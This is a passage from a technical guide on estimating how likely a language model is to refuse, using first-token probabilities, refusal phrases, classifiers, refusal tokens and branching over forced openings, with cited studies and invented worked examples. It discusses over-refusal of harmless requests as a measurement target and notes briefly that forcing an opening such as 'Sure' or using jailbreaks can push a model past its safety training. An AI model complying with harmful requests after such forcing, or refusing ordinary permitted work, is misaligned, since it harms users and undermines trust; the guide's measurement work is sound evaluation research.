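The error can be large. Suppose an evaluator adds "I'm sorry, but I can't" to the two phrases in the Python example, and 85% of the replies that begin "I'm sorry" continue that way. The new phrase adds 0.69 and brings the total to 1.56, but a probability can't exceed 1. On a prompt where all these phrases were a tenth as likely, the total would rise from 0.087 to 0.156, and the error would be hard to notice because 0.156 is a plausible probability.

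Double counting can also create a false trend. Suppose that "I'm not able" has a probability of 0.30 throughout training, while the share of those replies that continue with the longer phrase rises from 20% to 80%. The sum then rises from 0.36 to 0.54, although the model is no more likely to refuse. Deleting every phrase that starts with another phrase on the list solves this.

Lu and colleagues used their score to track Qwen2.5-1.5B during safety training. The refusal probability for an ordinary request, "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms", reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. A greedy reply would probably not have shown this. The true figure may be lower because of the overlapping phrases.

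### The "I can't" proxy

Some researchers use a single phrase. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was to begin a reply with "I can't" by adding the probabilities of two token sequences, one with a straight apostrophe and one with a curly one. The two apostrophes produce different tokens, so neither sequence is a prefix of the other and no probability is counted twice.

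They tested this proxy on unusually good data. The model wrote full replies to 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and the researchers used a language model and human review to label each reply as a refusal or an answer. The model refused 3,516 prompts. According to the paper, the phrase accounted for about 88% of these refusals.

The phrase had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The phrase would put such a pair in the wrong order about 24% of the time, which is too often for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model will refuse a particular request.

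The measurement may be part of the problem. Habibi and colleagues report low log-probabilities even for prompts the model refused, and the thresholds they fitted for predicting refusals from the model's activations were around −28 on two of their three sets of prompts. A log-probability of −28 is less than one chance in a trillion, but a phrase that opens most of the model's refusals should be fairly likely on many refused prompts. One possible cause is that they read the probabilities at the wrong position, though the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. The 0.764 is therefore weak evidence about how well phrase scores can work in general.

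### Comparing refusal phrases with agreement phrases

A phrase's probability also depends on its length, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) correct for this in *Prefix Probing* by dividing each phrase's log-probability by its number of tokens. They then average the results over a set of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't provide help on that", and subtract the same average for a set of agreement phrases, such as "Of course, let's work through this step by step".

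Averaging the log-probability per token makes long and short phrases comparable, but the result no longer gives the probability of the phrase. A three-token phrase with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.65 and an average log-probability of −0.145. A ten-token phrase with 0.9 at every position has a probability of only 0.35 but a higher average, −0.105.

Yang and colleagues show how much the choice of phrases matters. They tried one shared set of handwritten phrases on eight open-weight models and measured how well the score separated harmful from harmless prompts. The AUROC ranged from 0.299 for Qwen3-8B to 0.912 for Qwen2.5-72B. A value below 0.5 means the score tended to rank harmless prompts above harmful ones.

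They then searched for better phrases for each model. Starting from an empty phrase, the search adds one token at a time and keeps the candidates whose average log-probability differs most between harmful and harmless prompts. A few dozen prompts are enough for this search. With the resulting phrases, the AUROC was between 0.827 and 0.915 for all eight models. Phrases found on a small model worked well on larger models of the same family, but phrases did not transfer well between reasoning models and ordinary chat models.

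To check a dozen phrases, the software can store its computations for the prompt and reuse them for every phrase instead of running a full pass each time. For Llama-3.1-70B, this cut the added time from 0.246 to 0.015 seconds per prompt.

However, the score detects harmful prompts, not refusals. The two often coincide, but someone studying over-refusal cares about the cases where they don't. If the model refuses the harmless Python question, a good refusal score should be high even though a good harm detector should score the question low. An evaluator could run the same search on refused and answered prompts instead.

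### A classifier on the whole distribution

All the scores so far depend on a list of tokens or phrases. *Do Stop Me Now* avoids the list by comparing whole distributions. Its two researchers built a dataset of about 3,000 chats in four classes:

- **Refusal:** harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench, some of them placed after a harmless exchange.
- **Chat:** about 500 requests from Alpaca, plus longer conversations that continue with a legitimate question.
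- **Thanks:** conversations that end with the user thanking the assistant.
- **Hello:** about 30 greetings with no request.

For each chat, the researchers recorded the log-probability of every token at the first position of the reply. They then used a nearest-neighbor classifier (k = 3), which finds the three labeled chats whose distributions are most similar to a new chat's and picks the most common class among them. They divided the data into five parts, tested the classifier on each part using the other four as labeled examples, and averaged the results.

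| Model | What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Full distribution | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Full distribution | 0.995 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Full distribution | 0.994 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Top 20 tokens | 0.979 |
| GPT-4o | Top 20 tokens | 0.974 |

The top 20 tokens were nearly as useful as the full distribution, although the comparison is between different models. The paper also covers reasoning models, which need an empty thinking block before their first-token probabilities are read.

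These accuracies are much higher than the AUROC of 0.764 for "I can't", mainly because the task was easier. AdvBench requests are plainly harmful and most Alpaca requests are plainly harmless, so the dataset contains few borderline cases like the Python question. A model's first-token distribution is likely to differ greatly between the two kinds of request.

The labels also differ. *Do Stop Me Now* labels each chat by the source of its prompt, not by the model's reply, so an AdvBench request that the model answered would still count as a refusal. In the data from Habibi and colleagues, for example, the model answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones. A classifier that perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts would correctly predict whether the model refused for only about 81% of those 11,000 prompts.

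Related chats may have made the task even easier. The researchers built several chats from each original prompt and reused 250 thank-you messages across 500 conversations. The paper does not mention keeping related chats in the same part of the data, so some test chats may have shared a prompt or thank-you message with a labeled example.

The harder task does not fully explain the 0.764, because Howard and colleagues' activation classifier reached at least 0.992 with labels based on the model's own greedy replies. Part of the gap probably comes from relying on a single phrase.

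Some mistakes in *Do Stop Me Now* came from Alpaca requests that are stored in two parts, an instruction and the text it refers to. The researchers kept only the instruction, so "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" had no sentence below it. The distributions for such requests were close to those for refusals because the model was about to explain that it could not help. Similarly, when the system prompt forbade the model to give a Black Forest cake recipe, the distribution for a request for that recipe moved toward those for refusals.

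A high score can therefore mean that the model can't do the task, that the developer has forbidden it, or that the model treats the request as harmful. An evaluator studying over-refusal needs to separate these cases, but the first token is often not enough to tell them apart, since all three replies may begin with "I".

The main drawback of a classifier is that it needs labeled data, which the evaluator has to collect again for every model with a different vocabulary. Comparing log-probabilities gives a lot of weight to very unlikely tokens. A change from one in a billion to one in a trillion is as large on this scale as a change from 0.9 to 0.0009. Some of the classifier's accuracy may come from thousands of rare tokens that reflect the topic of the request, and these tokens would help less when the refused and answered prompts cover the same topics.

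### Reading the first ten tokens

A classifier can also use more than one position. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained model that uses the 50 most likely tokens at each of roughly the first ten positions of a reply to predict the chance that the finished reply will be unsafe.

The training target is also a probability. The researchers sampled 16 continuations of each partial reply, had a judge model label each one as safe or unsafe, and used the unsafe share as the target. A probability works better here than a single label because the same opening can lead to either kind of reply. Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate, which fell on the other side of the safety threshold from the 128-sample estimate in 3.6% of cases.

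Huang and colleagues measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and sampled risk. After ten tokens of Qwen3-8B's replies to one set of harmful prompts, it was 0.014 for their model and 0.115 for the best of 13 alternatives. But a version trained on the same targets scored 0.016 when it received only the chosen tokens, without the probabilities of the alternatives. Most of the improvement on Qwen3-8B therefore seems to come from the training targets. The probabilities helped more on Llama-3-8B, where they reduced the Brier score from 0.029 to 0.023.

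ProbGuard measures risk rather than refusal. A refusal to explain how to kill a Python process and a helpful explanation should both get a low risk score, because both are safe. To study over-refusal, an evaluator could train a similar model to predict the share of continuations that are refusals.

According to the model card for *ProbGuard*, the tool needs a target model that exposes its top-k probabilities as it generates text. ProbGuard was trained on lists of 50 tokens, so a list of 20 gives it fewer probabilities than it had in training. It also needs about ten tokens of an actual reply, and another sampled reply could start differently and get a different score.

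### Training a special refusal token

Developers can remove most of the guesswork by training a model to mark its refusals. The forum post *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models* (William_S, January 2023) proposed training the model to write a special token before each refusal. The software would delete the token before showing the reply to the user. The token's probability would then directly measure how likely a refusal is.

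The proposal also addressed a problem with sampling, which is that a model with a 99% chance of refusing a dangerous request still answers it about once in a hundred tries. If the software refuses whenever the token's probability exceeds a threshold, the decision no longer depends on chance. William_S noted that a model might learn to refuse without the token, in which case the token's probability would be only a lower limit on the chance of a refusal.

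Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea in *Refusal Tokens*. They trained Llama-3 8B on ordinary conversations and on CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline for various reasons. Each training reply began with either a refuse token or a respond token. They could then make the model write the refuse token whenever that token's probability exceeded a threshold T. Lowering T produces more refusals without retraining.

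The test set had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Jain and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score (maximum 1), which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of the 1,000 should-refuse requests that the model refused. Training with the two tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 before the researchers set any threshold, and the share of answerable requests that the model wrongly refused fell from 18.2% to 13.3%.

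Setting T to 0.1 made this model refuse more requests of every kind. Wrong refusals rose to 22.8%, and F1 fell to 0.938. Another version had five refuse tokens, one for each category of request in CoCoNot, such as unsafe, incomplete or unanswerable ones. Applying the same threshold to only two of these categories raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. The researchers chose this threshold using the same requests they tested it on, so the gain on new requests might be smaller.

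Separate tokens could also help with requests that lack context. If the request is "Translate the sentence below" with no sentence attached, a model trained this way can assign a high probability to the token for incomplete requests and a low one to the token for unsafe requests. The probability of "I" as the first token doesn't distinguish between the two categories.

The token does not guarantee the kind of reply that follows. With the single refuse token, a judge model compared the token with the finished reply:

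| First token | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1,019 | 29 |
| Respond | 46 | 277 |

About 3% of the replies that began with the refuse token were answers. Many of these included a disclaimer that the model had no personal opinions before answering the question. About 14% of the replies that began with the respond token were refusals, the case William_S had anticipated.

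The token's probability was not well calibrated either. Jain and colleagues compared predicted refusal rates with the refusals in finished replies and found an expected calibration error of 0.27. This error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates after grouping similar predictions. Doubling the softmax temperature reduced it to 0.23. A probability of 0.8 for the refuse token should therefore not be read as an 80% chance of refusal without checking.

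The results also depend on the training data. When it left out borderline examples that the model should answer, wrong refusals rose from 13.3% to 32.9%. The larger limitation for an outside evaluator is that the method requires training the model. Retraining a released model to add the token would change the behavior under study, so the method can't measure the model as it was released.

### Checking a score before using it

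The evaluator needs to test a refusal score on the model it will measure. The first step is to collect the model's full replies to several hundred borderline prompts, including some it refuses and some it answers. Clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts are less useful because almost any score will separate them.

A person or judge model then labels each reply. Hedged answers are often the hardest to label. When Jain and colleagues checked 150 of their judge's labels by hand, they found 13 errors. Twelve were hedged answers that the judge should have labeled as refusals under the dataset's rules. It helps to decide how to count such replies before labeling begins.

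Refusals from a separate safety filter do not belong in this sample, and there may be many of them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that the filter's share of a system's refusals ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the setting.

The evaluator next counts the first tokens of the labeled replies. The table shows invented results for 500 borderline prompts.

| First token | Refusals | Answers |
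|---|---|---|
| "I" | 150 | 24 |
| "Sorry" | 20 | 0 |
| "It" | 12 | 30 |
| "To" | 0 | 96 |
| Others | 18 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 300 |

A set containing "I" and "Sorry" covers 170 of the 200 refusals, or 85%. It also covers 24 of the 300 answers, a false-alarm rate of 8%. Adding "It" would raise coverage to 91% but more than double the false-alarm rate, to 18%. For most purposes, the smaller set is better.

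An evaluator should choose the tokens on one group of prompts, set the threshold on a second, and measure the final error rates on a third. Using the same prompts for all three would make the score look more accurate than it is. Reworded versions of one prompt should stay in the same group for the same reason. The best threshold depends on the purpose. An evaluator looking for rare refusals to read by hand can accept many false alarms, but one reporting a refusal rate should not.

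Even a low false-alarm rate can distort a refusal rate when refusals are rare. Suppose a score with 85% coverage and 8% false alarms is applied to a benchmark where the model refuses 5% of prompts. It flags 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.08, or 11.9% of them, more than twice the true rate. If m is the flagged share, c the coverage and f the false-alarm rate, the corrected refusal rate is

r = (m − f) / (c − f),

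which gives 5% again in this example. The correction works only if coverage and false alarms are about the same on the benchmark as on the validation prompts, so the two should contain similar kinds of requests.

The whole check has to be repeated for each model, and again after an update or a major change to the system prompt. The handwritten phrases in *Prefix Probing* had an AUROC of 0.836 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.299 on Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size from the same developer.

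## Following each candidate opening to its answer

The most probable first tokens do not correspond one-to-one with answers. "I" can begin "I can't help with that" or "I can help with that", while "To", "Use", "First" and "You" can all begin the same instructions for stopping a Python process. To find out what answer follows a token, an evaluator can make the model start its reply with that token and read what it writes next.

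A token that begins nearly all of a model's refusals can also begin many of its answers. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) sampled replies to open-ended questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama-3.1-8B began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. Qwen3-8B began 94.4% of its refusals with "I" or "As", compared with 0.8% of its other replies. But both models answered far more often than they refused, so the small percentages of other replies still amount to hundreds of replies. The counts imply that about 87% of Llama's replies beginning with "I" were refusals, compared with only about 60% of Qwen's replies beginning with "I" or "As".

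The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", which probably missed some that began differently. The shares are also averages over thousands of questions. "I" almost certainly leads to a refusal on a question that Llama nearly always refuses, but may rarely lead to one on an ordinary question, so an evaluator needs to measure the share on each prompt.

### Branching over the openings

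The procedure has five steps.

1. Read the first-token distribution and keep the k most probable openings, where k is large enough that the remaining probability hardly matters.
2. For each opening, append its token ID to the tokens of the prompt, after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.
3. Have the model continue from there several times. If the probabilities are raw, sample at a temperature of 1 without truncation, so that the continuations match them.
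4. Label each complete reply, including its opening, as a refusal, a hedged answer or a direct answer.
5. Multiply each opening's share of a response mode by the opening's probability, and add up the results.

In symbols, the last step is

P(mode) = Σ p(t) P(mode | t),

where the sum runs over the openings t. The model supplies p(t) directly, and the labeled continuations give an estimate of P(mode | t).

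The formula works because a language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. The next token has the same distribution whether the model or the evaluator chose "To". The continuations of a forced opening are therefore a fair sample of the replies the model would give after choosing that opening itself.

An evaluator can force a token in an open-weight model without special software. In vLLM, the evaluator adds the token's ID to the end of the prompt, as Kim and No (2026) explain in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, a paper on training reasoning models. The server can also reuse its computations for the prompt across all the branches. With a commercial model, the API has to let the evaluator supply the start of the reply, which the newest Claude models do not allow.

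Labeling takes the most judgment. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* labels each reply as full, partial or non-compliance by how much of the task it completes, not by whether it contains a refusal, because models sometimes write a refusal and then do the task. Two people labeled 100 replies and agreed on every one, and a GPT-5.5 judge matched the final human label on 95.

An evaluator needs to ask about hedging separately from compliance, as the judge prompts in *Jagged Judges* (2026) do. Those prompts count counterarguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats as hedging, and they warn the judge that a response starting with "I'm sorry" may still comply. The evaluator can then call a reply a refusal if it does not comply, a hedged answer if it complies but hedges, and a direct answer if it complies without hedging, but will need another rule for partial compliance.

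### The Python example

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 continuations of each of the three main openings in the Python example and gets these invented results.

| Opening | Probability | Refusals | Hedged answers | Direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.92 | 88% | 7% | 5% |
| "To" | 0.05 | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| "It" | 0.02 | 10% | 75% | 15% |
| Weighted sum | 0.99 | 0.813 | 0.083 | 0.094 |

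The openings that the evaluator followed give a refusal probability of 0.92 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.813. The evaluator did not follow the other 100 tokens, which have a combined probability of 0.01. If they all led to refusals, the total would be 0.823. The probability of a refusal is therefore between 0.813 and 0.823, apart from sampling error. Counting every answer that opens with "I" as a refusal would have given 0.92. The same method gives a probability of 0.083 to 0.093 for a hedged answer and 0.094 to 0.104 for a direct answer.

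About half of the direct answers and three-quarters of the hedged answers begin with "I", although the first-token distribution suggested that direct answers begin with "To" and hedged answers with "It". Only 5% of answers beginning with "I" are direct, compared with 90% of those beginning with "To", but "I" is so much more common that the two openings lead to about as many direct answers. An evaluator who took 0.05 as the probability of a direct answer would underestimate it by almost half.

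The sum also corrects the score based on refusal phrases. In this example, "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" had a combined probability of 0.866, but replies that begin with "I" and refuse had a total probability of only 0.810. So at least 5.6% of replies start with one of these phrases and then help, such as "I'm sorry your process is stuck. Try this command."

### How many continuations to sample

The weights are exact, so the sampling error comes from the continuations. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, give the variance of this kind of weighted estimate. If q(t) is the share of refusals after opening t, and n(t) is the number of continuations sampled from it, then

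variance = Σ p(t)² q(t) (1 − q(t)) / n(t).

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Because the formula squares each opening's probability, almost all of the error in the Python example comes from the opening "I". The table compares three ways of using 300 replies.

| How the evaluator spends 300 replies | Standard error of the refusal probability |
|---|---|
| 100 from each opening | 0.030 |
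| 280 from "I", 10 from "To", 10 from "It" | 0.018 |
| 300 ordinary samples with no forced opening | 0.023 |

Splitting the replies equally among the openings shows more about where the less common ones lead, since 300 ordinary samples would include only about 15 replies that begin with "To" and 6 that begin with "It". If the evaluator only wants the refusal rate, ordinary sampling is better. An evaluator who wants both can generate a few dozen continuations of every opening, then generate the rest from the most probable one.

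The formula also implies that halving the error takes four times as many continuations. Bigelow and colleagues checked this on multiple-choice questions by comparing estimates from separate sets of samples, and the error fell at almost exactly the predicted rate. So when two small batches of continuations give different refusal rates, chance is usually enough to explain the difference.

Another way to reduce the error is to split a mixed opening into longer ones. "I" could become "I'm", "I cannot" and "I assume", each with its own probability and continuations. This helps if the longer openings lead to clearly different replies. Howard and colleagues' decoding method compares a partial reply with a list of known refusal openings after every token. It continues while the text could still become one of them, as "I" could, and stops once the text matches none. An evaluator could use the same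 rule to decide how far to extend each opening, stopping when it completes a known refusal phrase or can no longer match any.

### What earlier branching studies found

Researchers used branching to look for hidden reasoning before they used anything like it to study refusals. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) studied mostly base models, which often answered a math question with just a number and got it wrong. They took the ten most probable first tokens, started a response with each, and let the model continue greedily. Some of the less likely openings led the model to work through the problem step by step.

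One question was whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered that it was an odd year. The fourth most probable opening led to "1964, an even year", which is correct.

To choose among the ten replies, Wang and Zhou measured the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens at each token of the final answer, and preferred replies where this gap was large. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% with greedy decoding to 63.2%. Sampling ten ordinary replies and combining their answers reached 40.6%. The researchers explain that the model strongly preferred to open with a direct answer, so ordinary samples rarely began any other way.

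The probability of a whole reply was a poor guide to whether it was correct. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, choosing the most probable of the ten replies gave 37% accuracy, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 72% for choosing by the gap.

These results show that a model can have an ability that doesn't appear in its usual replies, but not how often a user would see it, because Wang and Zhou selected the best branch instead of weighting the branches by probability. They also took only one greedy continuation from each opening, which is too few to estimate P(mode | t).

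In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) branched at every token of a reply from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, following up to ten alternatives that each had a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations per alternative and used a second model to extract each final answer. They then weighted the answers by the probability of the alternative that led to them, to estimate how likely each answer was at every position.

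In many replies, this distribution changed abruptly at a single token. In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely for 33 tokens, until the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara, an incorrect answer. The share of questions with at least one such change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task about joining the last letters of names. The first-token probabilities would have shown that several answers were possible, but not where the reply would settle on one.

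The full analysis used about a million tokens per reply, which cost about $2. Branching only at the first position takes 45,000 tokens with three openings, 100 continuations per opening and 150 tokens per continuation. *Forking Fast* reduces the tokens needed for the full analysis by combining results from neighboring positions, but this does not help an evaluator who branches at only one position.

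The 2024 formula weights each continuation by its probability, which is right for a sum over every possible continuation. But sampled continuations already appear in proportion to their probability, so each should count equally.

Second, a 5% cutoff can bias the result. In the Python example, it would drop "It" and leave 0.03 of the probability unexamined, so the refusal probability could be anywhere from 0.811 to 0.841. An evaluator who instead rescaled the weights of "I" and "To" to add up to one would get 0.836, outside the correct range of 0.813 to 0.823. Rescaling is accurate only if the dropped openings lead to refusals as often as the others, and "It" rarely leads to one.

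### Why a probable opening is not a confident answer

Kim and No used math problems to test how the probability of a model's first token relates to its confidence in its answer. They ranked the possible first tokens of each reply by probability, forced the one at a given rank, and let the model write the rest as usual. The table shows their results on GSM8K for four tuned models.

| Model | Probability of top opening | Probability of 20th opening | Correct after top opening | Correct after 20th opening |
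|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.653 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.773 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.995 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 96.66% | 96.63% |

The tuned Gemma4-31B gave its top opening a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 3 in 10 million, yet it solved almost exactly the same share of problems after either. The 0.995 therefore measures a preference for how to start. Most of these openings are words such as "First", "Let" or "To", which barely restrict what the model writes next, so many of them can lead to the same solution.

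In the weighted sum, P(correct | t) is close to 0.97 for both of these openings. If it is similar for the others, the overall probability of a correct answer is also about 0.97, however the model divides its probability among the openings.

The base version of Gemma4-31B spread its probability more widely over the openings than the tuned version did, and its accuracy fell from 70.01% after the top opening to 55.30% after the twentieth. Tuning made the preference for one opening much stronger and removed nearly all of the connection between an opening's probability and the accuracy of the answer that followed. Kim and No point out that the comparison can't show which stage of training was responsible.

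*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) found the same narrowing at the start of replies. It measured the effective number of choices a model has for its next token, which is the exponential of the entropy. In the Python example, the entropy of 0.40 corresponds to about 1.5 choices. Tuning reduced the effective number of choices by a factor of two to five over whole replies, and the largest drop at the beginning was from 12 to 1.2. Giving a base model a short opening in the style of a tuned model also quickly reduced its number of choices. As with refusals, tuning may partly work by selecting openings that the base model could already continue. The study truncated the distributions at a top-p of 0.9, so its figures leave out rare openings.

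The first token matters for refusals, even though the accuracy in the table is flat. A solution is about equally likely to be right whether it begins with "First" or "Let", but a reply that begins with "I" is much more likely to be a refusal than one that begins with "To". When Qi and colleagues forced base models to begin with "I cannot" or similar words, harmful replies became much rarer. After checking where the openings lead, an evaluator can use first-token probabilities to estimate how likely a refusal is. These probabilities don't measure whether an answer is correct, so a probability of 0.05 for "To" does not mean that the instructions after it have a 5% chance of being right.

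### What hedged openings reveal

An opening that sounds uncertain also doesn't reliably predict the rest of the reply. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B answered wrongly. This model's refusals usually begin with "As", so Kazei forced that opening to see whether the wrong answers would turn into refusals. About one reply in three became a refusal, and most of the others still gave an answer.

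The experiment used a very small model and questions on which the model normally began with something other than "As". A refusal may be much more likely on a question where the model would normally begin with "As". Like the WMDP figures, this is a reason to measure P(mode | t) on the prompt under test rather than copy it from another prompt.

Hedging in a finished answer is only a weak sign that the answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of overconfidence in language models, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But three-quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge. A score based on the strength of the hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. So even an evaluator who knew the exact probability of a hedged answer would learn little from it about how often the model is wrong.

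A hedged phrase can also change the answer that follows it. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) tested GPT-3 on trivia questions with different expressions of certainty in the prompt. Accuracy was 42% with "I'm certain it's" and 56% with "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The size of the effect may differ in newer models, but an evaluator who forces a hedged opening should not assume that the reply is the usual answer with a caveat added.

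### Reporting each branch with its weight

A forced opening can produce replies that a model would almost never give by itself. The solutions that Gemma4-31B wrote after its twentieth opening are fluent and usually correct, but a user would see that opening only about once in three million replies. If the request is dangerous, reporting the reply without the probability of its opening could make a model look much less safe than it is.

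Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.0001 after such a request, and 80% of the continuations are harmful. The model then complies in 80% of tests that force this opening, but the opening adds only 0.00008, or 1 in 12,500, to the overall probability of a harmful reply. The 80% figure shows what could happen if an attacker can choose the opening, and the 1 in 12,500 figure applies when nobody does. Openings this improbable also need more careful methods, because small errors in their probabilities can matter a lot.

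Pooling the branches without weights causes a similar error. If the evaluator in the Python example counted all 300 forced replies equally, the refusal rate would be 33% and the rate of direct answers 37%. The correct figures are about 81% and 9%.

Kim and No train models on replies from several openings, chosen with equal chances from the top 20, so that the model can learn from solutions it would rarely try. They deliberately don't weight the replies by their true probabilities, because that would give the rare ones almost no influence on the training. An evaluator who borrows their sampling method has to add those weights.

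An instruction in the prompt can have much the same effect as a forced opening. Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.1-8B refused more than half the time in open-ended form and presented them with four answer options. The probability of "I" as the first token was about 0.5. When they added an instruction to reply with only a letter, that probability fell to about 0.05, and the probability of the correct letter rose to about 0.75. An evaluator who tested only the version with the instruction would see very few refusals. Unlike a forced token, the instruction changes the prompt, so the evaluator can't correct for it by weighting the results with the original token probabilities and has to report the two versions as separate tests.

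For each branch, a report should give the exact opening, its probability, the number of continuations and the share of those continuations in each response mode. It should also give the total probability of the openings that nobody followed, so that readers can work out how much those openings could change the weighted sums.

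## Models that think before they answer

When a model writes a thinking block, the first token it generates begins its reasoning instead of its answer, so the probability of "I" there is no longer a useful sign of refusal.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, gave harmful requests to two reasoning models that DeepSeek built on Llama and Qwen models, and sampled many replies. Nearly all the replies began with "Okay" or "Alright", including those that ended in a refusal. The first-token probability was 0.55 for "Okay" and 0.45 for "Alright". "I" came third, with a probability that rounded to zero.

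Sometimes the first token is the marker that opens the thinking block rather than "Okay". Some chat templates include this marker, while others leave the model to write it. In the second case, the marker has a probability near 1 whatever the user asked, so the evaluator has to add it to the prompt to see how the reasoning begins.

### Three places to read

| Position | What the distribution describes | Cost per reading |
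|---|---|---|
| Start of the thinking | How the model begins to reason | One pass |
| Start of the answer, after thinking that the model wrote | How the answer begins, given that reasoning | One full thinking block and one pass |
| Start of the answer, after an empty thinking block | How the answer begins without any reasoning | One pass |

First-token probabilities measured after the model has thought are closest to what users get, but they change from one thinking block to the next. Using an empty thinking block makes the measurement repeatable and takes little compute, but it leaves out the effect of the thinking.

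### The empty thinking block

*Do Stop Me Now* tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, using an empty thinking block. The researchers began the assistant's turn with the marker that opens the thinking, immediately followed by the marker that closes it, and recorded the log-probabilities of the next token. Their nearest-neighbor classifier had an accuracy of 0.998 on both models, or about six errors in 3,000 chats.

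As with the other models in that study, the labels came from the prompts rather than the replies. This makes a large difference for the DeepSeek model. When Yang and colleagues let it think, a judge model rated 35% of its replies to AdvBench requests as unsafe, so a classifier that predicted a refusal for every one of these requests would be wrong at least a third of the time.

First-token probabilities read after an empty thinking block describe the model with its thinking switched off. Some models have a setting for this, such as Qwen3, whose template inserts an empty block when a developer turns thinking off. For these models, the reading describes a mode that people use. The two models in *Do Stop Me Now* have no such setting, and their users would not normally see the replies that follow an empty block.

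Switching thinking off does not always stop the reasoning. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on competition math problems with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with thinking on. The first token after an empty thinking block could therefore begin more reasoning instead of the answer. This is probably less of a problem for a simple request like the Python question.

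The empty block can also make refusals more common. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studied reasoning models that do poorly on safety tests, using a classifier trained on their activations. Signs of refusal dropped sharply at the end of the thinking, and the models refused more often when the researchers cut the thinking short by inserting the closing marker. An empty-block reading would probably overestimate how often such models refuse in normal use.

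### How early the outcome is predictable

Leaving out a model's thinking would do little harm if thinking rarely changed whether the model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested whether it does in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), using four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past a model's safety training. They also used 2,885 harmless prompts from over-refusal benchmarks, and added more for one experiment to make 6,750. Four safety classifiers labeled each final answer with the thinking removed, and an answer counted as a refusal if at least three labeled it as one.

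The researchers trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's last-layer representation of the first thinking token, which is the list of numbers from which the model computes its next prediction. The probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers, was 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. Probes at earlier positions did poorly over most of the prompt but improved sharply near its end.

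A second classifier received only the text of the first thinking token, and its predictions were close to chance. The classifier's AUROC was exactly 0.500 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, as it would be if every thinking block began with the same word.

An evaluator could also use the full first-token distribution, which the study did not test. The table combines results for harmful and harmless prompts.

| Information used | What it contains | AUROC |
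|---|---|---|
| Sampled first token | One word, such as "Okay" | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Full first-token distribution | The probability of every possible first token | Not tested |
| Internal representation | The numbers behind the next prediction | 0.90 to 0.97 |

The first-token distribution could still predict refusals well even though the sampled token predicts them poorly. Suppose "Okay" always has a probability of 0.55 on prompts that the model will refuse and 0.45 on prompts that it will answer. The probability would separate the two groups perfectly, but a single sampled token would give an AUROC of only 0.55.

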